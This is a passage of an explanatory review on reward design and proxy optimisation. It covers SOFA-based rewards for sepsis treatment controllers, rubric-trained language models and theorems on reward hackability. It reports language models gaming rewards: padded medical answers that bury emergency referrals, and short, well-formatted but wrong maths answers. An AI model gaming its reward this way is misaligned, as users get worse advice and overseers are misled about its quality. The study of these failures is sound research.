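The score improves by three points in both cases, although the patient is no better in the first and worse in the second. A pressure of 40 would also score 1.

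Including the drug dose in the score makes sense when a doctor chooses the dose. A patient who needs a high dose to keep a pressure of 75 is sicker than one who manages 75 unaided, and the pressure alone would not show this. In Deveci and colleagues' study, 84% of the patients who died had needed a vasopressor on admission, compared with 21% of the survivors. But this link exists because doctors give more of the drug to sicker patients. If a controller chose the dose for its effect on the score, a low dose would no longer indicate recovery.

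Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) note in *MedGym*, a benchmark that simulates patients, that the score depends on the treatment as well as on the patient. Their own version depends on treatment even more, because the circulation points come entirely from the vasopressor dose. The reward also subtracts a further penalty for using the drug. None of the simulated sepsis patient's six measurements is blood pressure, so a controller could withhold the drug from a patient in shock and no measurement would directly show the pressure falling. In the simulator's basic equations, vasopressors also raise lactate. A neural network trained on real records corrects those equations and may capture some of the harm of withholding the drug, but Wang and colleagues caution that the simulator has not been validated for predicting real treatment effects.

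They also measured safety separately from the score, as the share of time that lactate stayed below 4 mmol/L. Letting controllers trained on groups of similar patients choose when to intervene lowered the average SOFA score from 7.23 to 7.16, but it also lowered the share of safe time from 91.5% to 88.4%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between patients, so this is only weak evidence that the score can improve while safety worsens.

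### SOFA-2

The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, still counts treatments towards the score. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, describe it as updated to include modern organ support. Lobo and colleagues say the additions include more vasopressors, dialysis and mechanical support for the circulation. SOFA-2 now also counts treatment for delirium as a sign of brain dysfunction. A controller in charge of all these treatments would have more ways to lower the score by withdrawing one.

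Where dialysis is unavailable, one of the new rules lets doctors score a patient on whether they qualify for it. Because that rule scores the need for treatment, leaving the need unmet would not improve the score. If the score counted the need for every treatment this way, available or not, a controller would gain much less by withholding care.

Sedation lowers a patient's score on the coma scale even if the brain is unharmed. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, an earlier call for an update, identified this as a confounder, and the revised score, SOFA-2, has specific criteria for sedated patients.

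In Deveci and colleagues' patients, the revision barely changed how well the score predicted death, with the figure rising from 84.3% to 84.5%. SOFA-2's developers had no reason to remove treatments from a score meant to describe patients. But Lobo and colleagues expect hospitals to link SOFA-2 to AI systems that support treatment decisions, which could make the problem more important.

### Thresholds and missing tests

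SOFA turns continuous measurements into whole points, so a tiny change can count for more than a large one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, illustrate this with platelets, which help blood to clot. A count of 99 thousand per microlitre scores 2 points, while 102 and 149 both score 1. Their version of the score replaces these steps with smooth curves. The table compares the two versions and also gives the reward under Raghu and colleagues' formula if nothing else changes.

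| Change in platelet count | Fall in SOFA | Reward | Fall in smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 102 | 1 | +0.125 | 0.05 |
| 102 to 149 | 0 | −0.025 | 0.94 |

The larger recovery slightly reduces the controller's reward, because the formula penalises any score above zero that stays the same. The formula also slightly favours an unstable patient. A score that goes from 6 to 7 and back gives a net reward of zero over two windows, while a steady 6 gives −0.05.

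Smoothing solves the problem with the thresholds, but the score still includes drug doses. It does help with the patient taken off norepinephrine, because low blood pressure can now score more than 1 point. The formula appears to be 14 minus a fifth of the pressure, which gives 2 points at 60 and 4 points at 50. Stopping the drug would still improve the score by 2 points if the pressure stayed at 60, but would not improve it if the pressure fell to 50.

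A score also changes only when someone takes a new measurement. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) warn that a controller that orders blood tests might avoid them so as not to receive evidence that an infection was getting worse. Wang and colleagues follow the common practice of filling gaps in their records with the last value, so a skipped test would leave that part of the score unchanged. The sepsis controllers described here choose only treatments, so they cannot skip tests to keep the score from worsening.

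### How much the score counts against survival

Raghu and colleagues anticipated that the intermediate rewards might steer the controller away from optimising survival. They say they chose the coefficients and the cap on lactate so that these rewards would not outweigh the final one.

The reward gives survival much more weight than SOFA. Even a fall in SOFA from 24 to 0 would earn only 3, while the rewards for survival and death differ by 30. Stopping the norepinephrine lowers the score by three points and earns 0.375. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the controller gains by stopping the drug only if this raises the risk of death by less than 0.375/30, or 1.25 percentage points. A rise in lactate of 0.19 mmol/L would also cancel the gain. Still, an increase of 1.25 percentage points means one extra death in every 80 patients, which no doctor would accept for a better score.

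The lactate term is harder to defend. A fall of 1 mmol/L adds 1.52 to the reward, about 12 times as much as a one-point improvement in SOFA. The cap, which was supposed to limit lactate's influence, also makes the total reward depend on how quickly lactate rises and falls. If lactate jumps by 6 mmol/L in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next six, the jump subtracts 2.0 and the falls add 9.1. The controller gains 7.1 even though lactate is back where it started, which is equivalent to raising the chance of survival by 24 percentage points. A controller probably could not bring this about with fluids and vasopressors, and nobody has reported one doing so.

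Liu and colleagues give the SOFA score far more influence. Their controller earns one point of reward for each point the score falls, loses 15 if the patient dies and gets no bonus for survival. A one-point fall in the score therefore offsets a rise of 6.7 percentage points in the risk of death, compared with 0.42 under Raghu and colleagues' reward.

The weight the reward gives to survival also depends on the death rate. About 13% of the patients in the 2017 study died, so preventing every death would have raised the reward as much as lowering each patient's score by 31 points, which is more than the whole scale. Liu and colleagues studied surgical patients, of whom 1.83% died. Preventing all of those deaths would be worth only about a quarter of a SOFA point per patient, so although their reward includes survival, in practice it mostly rewards improving the score.

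Liu and colleagues' controller sets only the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, so it cannot stop a patient's vasopressor. They estimate from past records that the best version would reduce mortality to 0.74%. They also classify doctors' past treatments as good or bad by how often the score improved, so any fault in the score would affect the evaluation as well as the training. Checking outcomes independently of the score would keep such a fault out of the evaluation.

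### What the controllers recommended

For patients with SOFA scores up to 15, Raghu and colleagues' controller used vasopressors sparingly, much as the doctors had. For sicker patients, Riachi and colleagues report that it recommended lower doses of both vasopressors and fluids than the doctors had given. This is what one would expect from a controller whose reward increases when it withholds drugs.

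A simpler explanation, which Riachi and colleagues attribute to a 2018 critique by Gottesman and others, is that doctors almost always treat the sickest patients aggressively, so the records hardly show what happens when they don't. In those records, aggressive treatment was followed by high scores and poor rewards, and the controller had no untreated patients for comparison. Raghu and colleagues also blame a shortage of data and advise against relying on the controller for these patients. Given how little a SOFA point affects the reward, missing data seems the more likely cause.

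A later controller by Komorowski and others, which Riachi and colleagues also review, was rewarded only for survival at 90 days. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. This fits the idea that rewarding a lower SOFA score discourages vasopressor use, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the idea is right. Researchers could test it by training the same controller on the same records with and without the SOFA terms in its reward.

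The usual evidence that such controllers would save lives is also weak. Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a doctor gave and the dose the controller recommended. For patients with medium scores, mortality was lowest when the two doses matched. Gottesman and others found that a policy of never treating anyone, or of treating at random, can produce a similar curve. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so if the policy always recommends a dose of zero, mortality rises with the gap whether or not the drug helps.

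Raghu and colleagues also estimated their controller's value statistically, by reweighting the records according to how closely the doctors' choices matched the controller's. Where a doctor chose differently, the weight dropped to zero and the estimate relied on a model's prediction instead. The researchers acknowledge that the result may be unreliable.

An experiment by Oberst and Sontag, described by Riachi and colleagues, shows that evaluating a treatment policy on patient records can badly overestimate its performance. They used a simple sepsis simulator to generate 1,000 patient records and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the controller. Standard methods gave the resulting policy a high value, but it did poorly when tested in the simulator. It recommended stopping treatment for one patient because every visible vital sign was normal, while the hidden glucose level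 was dangerously low. The simulator did not use SOFA, so the same kind of error could affect a controller rewarded only for the patient's outcome.

### What researchers reward instead

Rewarding survival alone removes the score's faults, but it slows the controller's learning and makes estimates of the controller's value noisier. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded reductions in a predicted risk of death. Riachi and colleagues object that such a prediction reflects how doctors treated similar patients, so it may not hold for patients whom the controller treats differently.

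They also describe a way to keep frequent rewards without changing which policy is best, published by Ng and others in 1999. The designer picks a function Φ that rates each state and adds this bonus at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and γ is the weight on later rewards. Suppose Φ is −0.125 times the SOFA score, and zero once treatment has ended. Adding up the bonuses over a whole stay with the same weights cancels the intermediate terms and leaves 0.125 times the score on arrival. Stopping the norepinephrine would still earn an early bonus, but later terms would offset it by the end of the stay. The total is the same for every course of treatment, so the score's faults cannot make a worse treatment look better.

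Neither Raghu and colleagues' reward nor the reward based on predicted risk has this form. Moreover, the guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, and a controller trained on limited records may learn a different one.

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) adds a reward for decisions that are easy to justify. Two programs present evidence from the patient's record for competing treatments, and a model that stands in for a human judge picks the better-supported one. Sukovic and Radanovic evaluate the controller on separate records, counting +1 for a discharge and −1 for a death. The evaluation is therefore based on patient outcomes, but the judge is another proxy, and the test still relies on past records.

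### A drug that raised blood pressure and deaths

A clinical trial of the drug 546C88 provides direct evidence that a marker can improve in septic patients while survival gets worse. The trial did not involve a learned controller. The drug blocks the production of nitric oxide, which widens the blood vessels in septic shock, the stage of sepsis when blood pressure collapses. *Pressor Response to Noradrenaline in the Setting of Septic Shock* summarises earlier studies of this type of drug, which found that it raised blood pressure, cut the need for norepinephrine by 40% and reduced the amount of blood the heart pumped.

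Doctors in 124 intensive care units gave 797 patients either the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88 or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. They adjusted the dose to hold mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mm Hg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. *Vasopressor Therapy*, a review, says the drug raised blood pressure as expected. But *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004) reports that 259 of 439 patients on the drug (59%) died within 28 days, compared with 174 of 358 on the placebo (49%). The trial ended early because of the safety board's review. Because most of the excess deaths were from cardiovascular failure, *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* suggests that the drug may have narrowed the blood vessels too much.

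The original SOFA table does not list 546C88 among its vasopressors. If the drug restored a patient's blood pressure and doctors withdrew the norepinephrine, the circulation score could fall from 4 to 0. The scores for other organs might not have shown the harm either, since fewer patients on the drug died of multiple organ failure.

Whether a controller would have favoured 546C88 depends on how its reward weighs the score against survival. With Raghu and colleagues' coefficients, and ignoring lactate, the average SOFA score would have had to fall by about 25 points to outweigh the extra deaths, which is impossible on a 24-point scale. With Liu and colleagues' coefficients, a fall of 1.6 points would have been enough.

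## Language models trained on weighted checklists

Developers train some language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. Another language model, called the judge, checks each answer against the list, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. The arithmetic is the same as for a health index, although the reward rates the quality of an answer rather than the condition of a system's parts. Language models also allow experiments that would be impractical on a bridge or a spacecraft, because researchers can train the same model several times on the same criteria and change only how they combine the criteria.

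The evidence here comes from training experiments on small research models. Language models, not doctors, rated the medical answers, and none of the models advised real patients.

### Cheap criteria

Rubrics are useful when no program can check whether an answer is right, as with medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual reward as

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also give negative weights to things an answer should avoid. The denominator then includes only the positive weights, and the formula limits R to between 0 and 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this kind of sum or average as the default in the field.

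One training question comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just said, earns 8, and describing whiplash as a common injury earns 7. Together, those two remarks earn 15 points, more than an answer loses by leaving out the warning signs.

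To measure this incentive, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recalculated the reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points a harmless rewording added. Training on this reward favours collecting easy criteria, much as the survey craft's health score favoured fixing minor parts.

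### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the results of training two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on rewards of this kind. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

The study used two measures from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria. Coverage is the score on detailed, question-specific criteria that resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising doctors and kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

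Training with the weighted sum raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that message, one of which was to avoid burying the emergency referral in a long answer.

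Two judge models also compared the smaller model's answers from before and after training, without seeing a rubric or knowing which was which. Among the pairs where a judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answer from before training 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored coverage and appropriateness. In a separate check, its agreement with doctors' judgements was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the average doctor's 0.65.

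### Changing only the aggregation

To find the cause, the researchers changed how the judge's findings became a reward, while keeping the wording of the criteria and the training method fixed. In one version, they grouped the criteria and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. They also tested ProRubric, their own remedy, which rewrites each group as a short description. The table shows averages over three training runs of the smaller model.

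| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

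Adjusting the weights directly tested whether a designer can protect the vital part by giving it more weight. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped either. A strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4 because the model learned so little.

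These results are good evidence that the weighted sum contributed to the loss of appropriateness, but changing the aggregation recovered only a third to two-fifths of that loss. The paper attributes the rest to ProRubric's groups, whose scores are still added together, so extra material in one group can still raise the total. The single-group version casts doubt on this explanation because its appropriateness was no higher, even though it has no other group to offset a failure. However, weaker learning may have lowered its result.

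Missing criteria probably explain part of the loss. When the researchers added one criterion to the weighted sum, requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping achieved. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers reasonably left it out of their method because it closely resembles what the doctors' criteria measure.

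The improvement fits an earlier explanation from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found the same reversal, in which judges with a rubric preferred the trained model and judges without one preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. They attributed the reversal to rubrics that leave out important failings.

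*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) provides further evidence that the way scores are combined matters. When Xia, Xu and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on chat rubrics, its total score kept rising while its score on criteria for conciseness fell. They then sorted the criteria into five subjects, compared the eight answers to each prompt on each subject separately, and gave every subject equal weight. The total rubric score rose about as fast as before, but the model's average score late in training on Arena-Hard, a separate chat benchmark, was 72.5, compared with 67.4 under the original method. Randomly leaving out half the criteria, a method from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), gave 69.5. In medicine, where the subjects' weights were more even to begin with, the two methods did about equally well.

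In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with a weighted sum lowered scores on a more general test of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement. Grouping the original criteria also recovered little of the loss in science, where a criterion may require a full derivation and naming the topic earns no credit.

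### All-or-nothing groups

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each rubric's items into two to five groups before training starts. Each group has a failure clause, which names a fault that forfeits the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. For the car accident, the groups are recognising the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20).

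This prevents easy criteria from offsetting a critical one in the same group, but the groups can still offset one another. An answer that failed to send the patient for urgent care could still earn 174 of the 233 points (75%) by passing the other three groups.

A strict group can also treat a minor omission like a major one. The emergency group requires advice not to eat or drink, so an answer that sent the patient to hospital without this advice would earn nothing for that group, the same as an answer that did neither. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some criteria as essential and sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails any of them. An answer that passes them all can still earn separate credit for the other criteria. This would suit the car accident better, as long as someone marked the right criteria as essential.

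Strict grouping also weakens the learning signal. If all eight answers to a question get the same reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them. With a single group, this happened for 63% to 66% of questions, which is about how often all eight answers would fail if each had a 5% chance of passing. Several groups allow more distinct totals and so fewer ties, which is consistent with ProRubric's higher coverage.

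A vital criterion also earns credit less often. If an answer meets the rest of a group only one time in ten, meeting the last criterion earns points only one time in ten. This removes the reward for isolated easy remarks, but also most of the reward for a correct referral in an otherwise poor group. A gentler version that graded each group from 0 to 3 did about as well as ProRubric, scoring 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage. The benefit therefore seems to come from judging related criteria together, and strictness may not be necessary.

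Grouping also requires the judge to check every part of a compound requirement, which judges often fail to do. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases where a judge gave credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. ProRubric combines separate criteria into compound requirements, so its judge may make this mistake more often.

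It is unclear whether training with ProRubric improves a model's medical advice. In the blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's about two-thirds of the time, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's 80% of the time. Training the model to imitate example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lowered scores on a medical and a science multiple-choice test.

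### Different rewards with the same total

Training on a weighted sum can also go wrong when every reward in it is accurate. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1: one for a correct answer, one for using the required format, and one for staying within a length limit.

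When a checklist gives correctness and format equal weight, a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format. Training uses only the total, so it rewards both answers equally. Between steps 35 and 40 of one training run, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted answers that were usually wrong.

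The limits on length help to explain why short, wrong answers could earn more reward than long attempts at hard problems. The length reward falls from 1 to 0 between 2,800 and 3,000 tokens (word fragments), and generation stops at 3,000. Suppose a long attempt earns all 3 points if it succeeds and nothing if it reaches the limit first. A short, wrong answer earns 2 points every time, so the long attempt has a higher average reward only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. Once most of the eight answers are short and wrong, their total scores are also nearly equal, which leaves little training signal to correct the model.

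Yuan and colleagues' remedy changes the weights during training. It gives a reward more weight if its average is below the others', if it varies a lot or if it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.1 while format and length both average 1. With the settings used for mathematics, the low average alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.65 and the others 0.175 each. The short wrong answer would then earn only 0.35, so a long attempt would earn more on average if it succeeded more than 12% of the time.

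The table gives average results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks, as percentages.

| Weights used in training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

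The model trained with adaptive weights has the highest accuracy and the lowest average of the three trained models. Anyone who picked a model by that average would choose one that was worse at mathematics than before training.

The same problem appeared when models had to answer questions with citations. The answer to one question, given in the supplied documents, was "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, cited description of a government department and never named him. On two such tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average correctness was 37.4 with fixed equal weights and 65.7 with adaptive weights. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved less, from 38.4 to 43.7.

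These are mostly single training runs, so some of the differences may be chance. The reported mathematics result comes from the best setting that Yuan and colleagues tried, and two other settings left accuracy slightly below the untrained model's. Fixed weights do not always cause a collapse. With PPO, another training algorithm, they gave an accuracy of 54.3%, close to the untrained model's, and they nearly doubled the accuracy of a different model, DeepSeek-Math-7B. The adaptive method has no information about which reward matters most, and it worked well in mathematics partly because the neglected reward was the one for correct answers.

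### Returning the whole repository

Even a single reward for a coding agent can be easy to maximise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a scoring tool called CodeProbe that for one day included a reward based on recall, the share of relevant material that an agent finds. An agent could earn a perfect score by returning the entire code repository. Jarmak noticed the flaw and withdrew the reward. She does not report that any agent exploited it.

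The replacement, F1, also counts precision, the share of returned material that is relevant. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either is low. If 10 files out of 1,000 are relevant, returning all of them gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, for an F1 of about 2%. Jarmak warns that F1 can still be gamed, for example by shaping the returned text to suit the scorer.

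Jarmak also warns against averaging test results, lint status (whether the code passes automatic style and error checks) and a rubric score into one score. The average becomes another target, and an agent could make up for failing tests with tidier code. A veto on failing tests would prevent that, but she notes that an unreliable veto can reject useful work.

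## What theory proves about optimising part of a purpose

The scores in the earlier cases failed for reasons particular to each design, such as the low price of a bridge column or the way SOFA counts drug doses. A more careful designer might have avoided any one of these faults. Researchers have also studied more generally when it is safe to optimise an objective that captures only part of a purpose, using proofs about simplified models and some simulations.

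### Attributes missing from the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who builds a robot to improve the world. The person cares about L attributes of the world but can describe only J of them to the robot (J < L). For example, a company that runs a content feed might care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the company might give the robot a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement.

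In the model, more of any attribute is always better for the person. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot improves the proxy as far as it can and gives no weight to anything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could still take resources from it to raise the proxy. They call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad.

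Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising only part of a purpose is bad. First, for any level of utility, the achievable states that reach that level must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. If the minimum is low enough for a given level of utility, continued optimisation then pushes utility below that level.

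A version of the survey craft with two attributes shows how this happens. Let c be the condition of its parts and d the data it returns. Suppose the engineers value both equally, so utility is c + d. The attributes share resources under the limit c² + d² ≤ 100, which has the same form as the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use for the content feed. The controller optimises only c.

| Stage | Condition (c) | Data (d) | Utility (c + d) |
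|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best balance | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Later | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Fixing neglected maintenance takes little away from data collection at first, so raising c from 2.8 to 6.0 reduces data by only 1.6 units. The last 0.4 units of condition reduce data by 2.8 units. The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value.

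Whether the craft ends up worse off depends on the floor, the minimum amount of data it must return. With a floor of 6 units, the controller would stop at a utility of 14, better than at the start. With any floor below 2.8 units, the craft ends up worse than it began. Utility cannot drop below 10 here because data cannot go below zero, but it could fall without limit in other cases, though only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse.

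The first condition also matters. If utility were 2c + d and each unit of data could always be exchanged for one unit of condition, every exchange would add one unit of utility, and ignoring the data would do no harm. The theorem excludes such cases. It typically applies when further increases in each attribute add less utility or become harder to achieve.

The theorem covers only attributes with no weight, as in the network experiment that left critical servers out of the reward. Most health indices give the vital part some weight, but a small weight may not be enough to protect it. If the craft's objective were 90% condition and 10% data, the controller would settle at about c = 9.9 and d = 1.1, for a utility of 11.0, which is still lower than at the start.

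The example also treats good condition as valuable in itself, when it is usually a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. Reaching the real goal gives a reward of M, but the controller must then wait a long time before it can get any more. Staying at the intermediate state gives an average reward of M/20 per step. If the controller could reach the goal only once every 100 steps, it would average M/100 per step, so it would get more reward by never pursuing the goal. A rover rewarded for a full battery could likewise get more reward by staying parked in the sun.

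### Holding attributes constant and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to avoid the loss. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is safe but can rule out useful changes. The survey craft starts with all its resources in use, so if its data must stay at 9.6, its condition cannot improve. Holding attributes constant is also hard when nobody has a complete list of them.

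The other is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against a robot that wastes resources, because such a robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person has time to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only if it puts the freed resources into the proxy. When replacing the proxy, the person should build the new one from the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. This guarantees an improvement as long as the robot doesn't change the world too much before the next replacement.

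On the survey craft, the operator would start with condition as the proxy and stop the controller when c and d were both about 7.1. If the operator did not check again until c had reached 9.6, utility would have fallen back to its starting value of 12.4. The controller must also leave the operator able to change the proxy.

Combining the two methods gives the strongest guarantee. If each new proxy covers only the attributes that give the most and the least utility for their resources, and the robot holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best achievable state. But the guarantee depends on the assumptions behind both methods, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each method is hard to implement. Updating the proxy also requires someone who can judge the omitted attributes, even if nobody could write them into the original objective.

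### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a broader model that doesn't assume shared resources or diminishing returns. They compare how two rewards rank a controller's possible policies. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under each reward. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves one total and worsens the other. A tie under either reward does not count.

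The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward function is written as a list of the rewards for cleaning each room, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
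| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen |

In the first row, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, but leaving out both the kitchen and the bedroom is not. The last two rows resemble an equally weighted health index, which works unless one part is worth more than several others combined.

The harmless proxy in the first row stops being harmless if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. They score 1 and 0.5 under the proxy, but 1 and 1.5 under the true reward.

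Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy reward is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant, or the two rank every policy identically, as they do when one is double the other. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception.

The proof depends on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, where the weights are the rewards for those actions. A controller that can freely adjust its action probabilities can make small changes to these frequencies in many directions. Unless the proxy and the true reward increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that score well on the proxy, or that rarely act at random, because small changes are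 still possible.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the original proof needs, which excludes sets where the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. A designer may still not have found such a proxy.

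The same paper extends the theory to errors in a controller's model of its environment. If the set of policies is large enough, an imperfect model will almost inevitably rank some pair of them in the wrong order, even if the reward is correct. This matters for designs such as the merged rover controller, which compares plans using predictions about sunlight and battery charge.

### How often optimisation does harm

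Neither theorem shows how often a real controller would do harm. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", since one misranked pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable. The controller may never come across that pair. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as a policy with a low proxy reward but an excellent true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely.

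Weak optimisation may even help. On the two-attribute survey craft, a controller that stopped at any point before c reached 9.6 would leave utility higher than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result describes where optimisation ends up if it continues, and many controllers stop much earlier.

Restricting the controller to a few actions gives only modest protection, because its health index can still rank them wrongly. The original survey craft had only two repair plans, and its index ranked the worse one higher. A person can at least check a short list. If a controller may repair or leave each of ten parts, there are 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs of combinations. A computer could compare these pairs quickly, but it is hard to establish how well each combination serves the system's purpose.

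In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used simulations to estimate how often optimising a proxy ends up reducing the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, and made proxies by blending each true reward with another random one. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This figure counts any fall, however small, and depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often a bridge planner or repair agent would go wrong.

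### Proxies that stay correlated with the purpose

The main reply to Skalse and colleagues is that their standard is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the purpose under familiar behaviour, which they call the base policy. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when a controller optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

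In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds normally go with shorter commutes. But the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Average speed rose, but commuting times became far worse.

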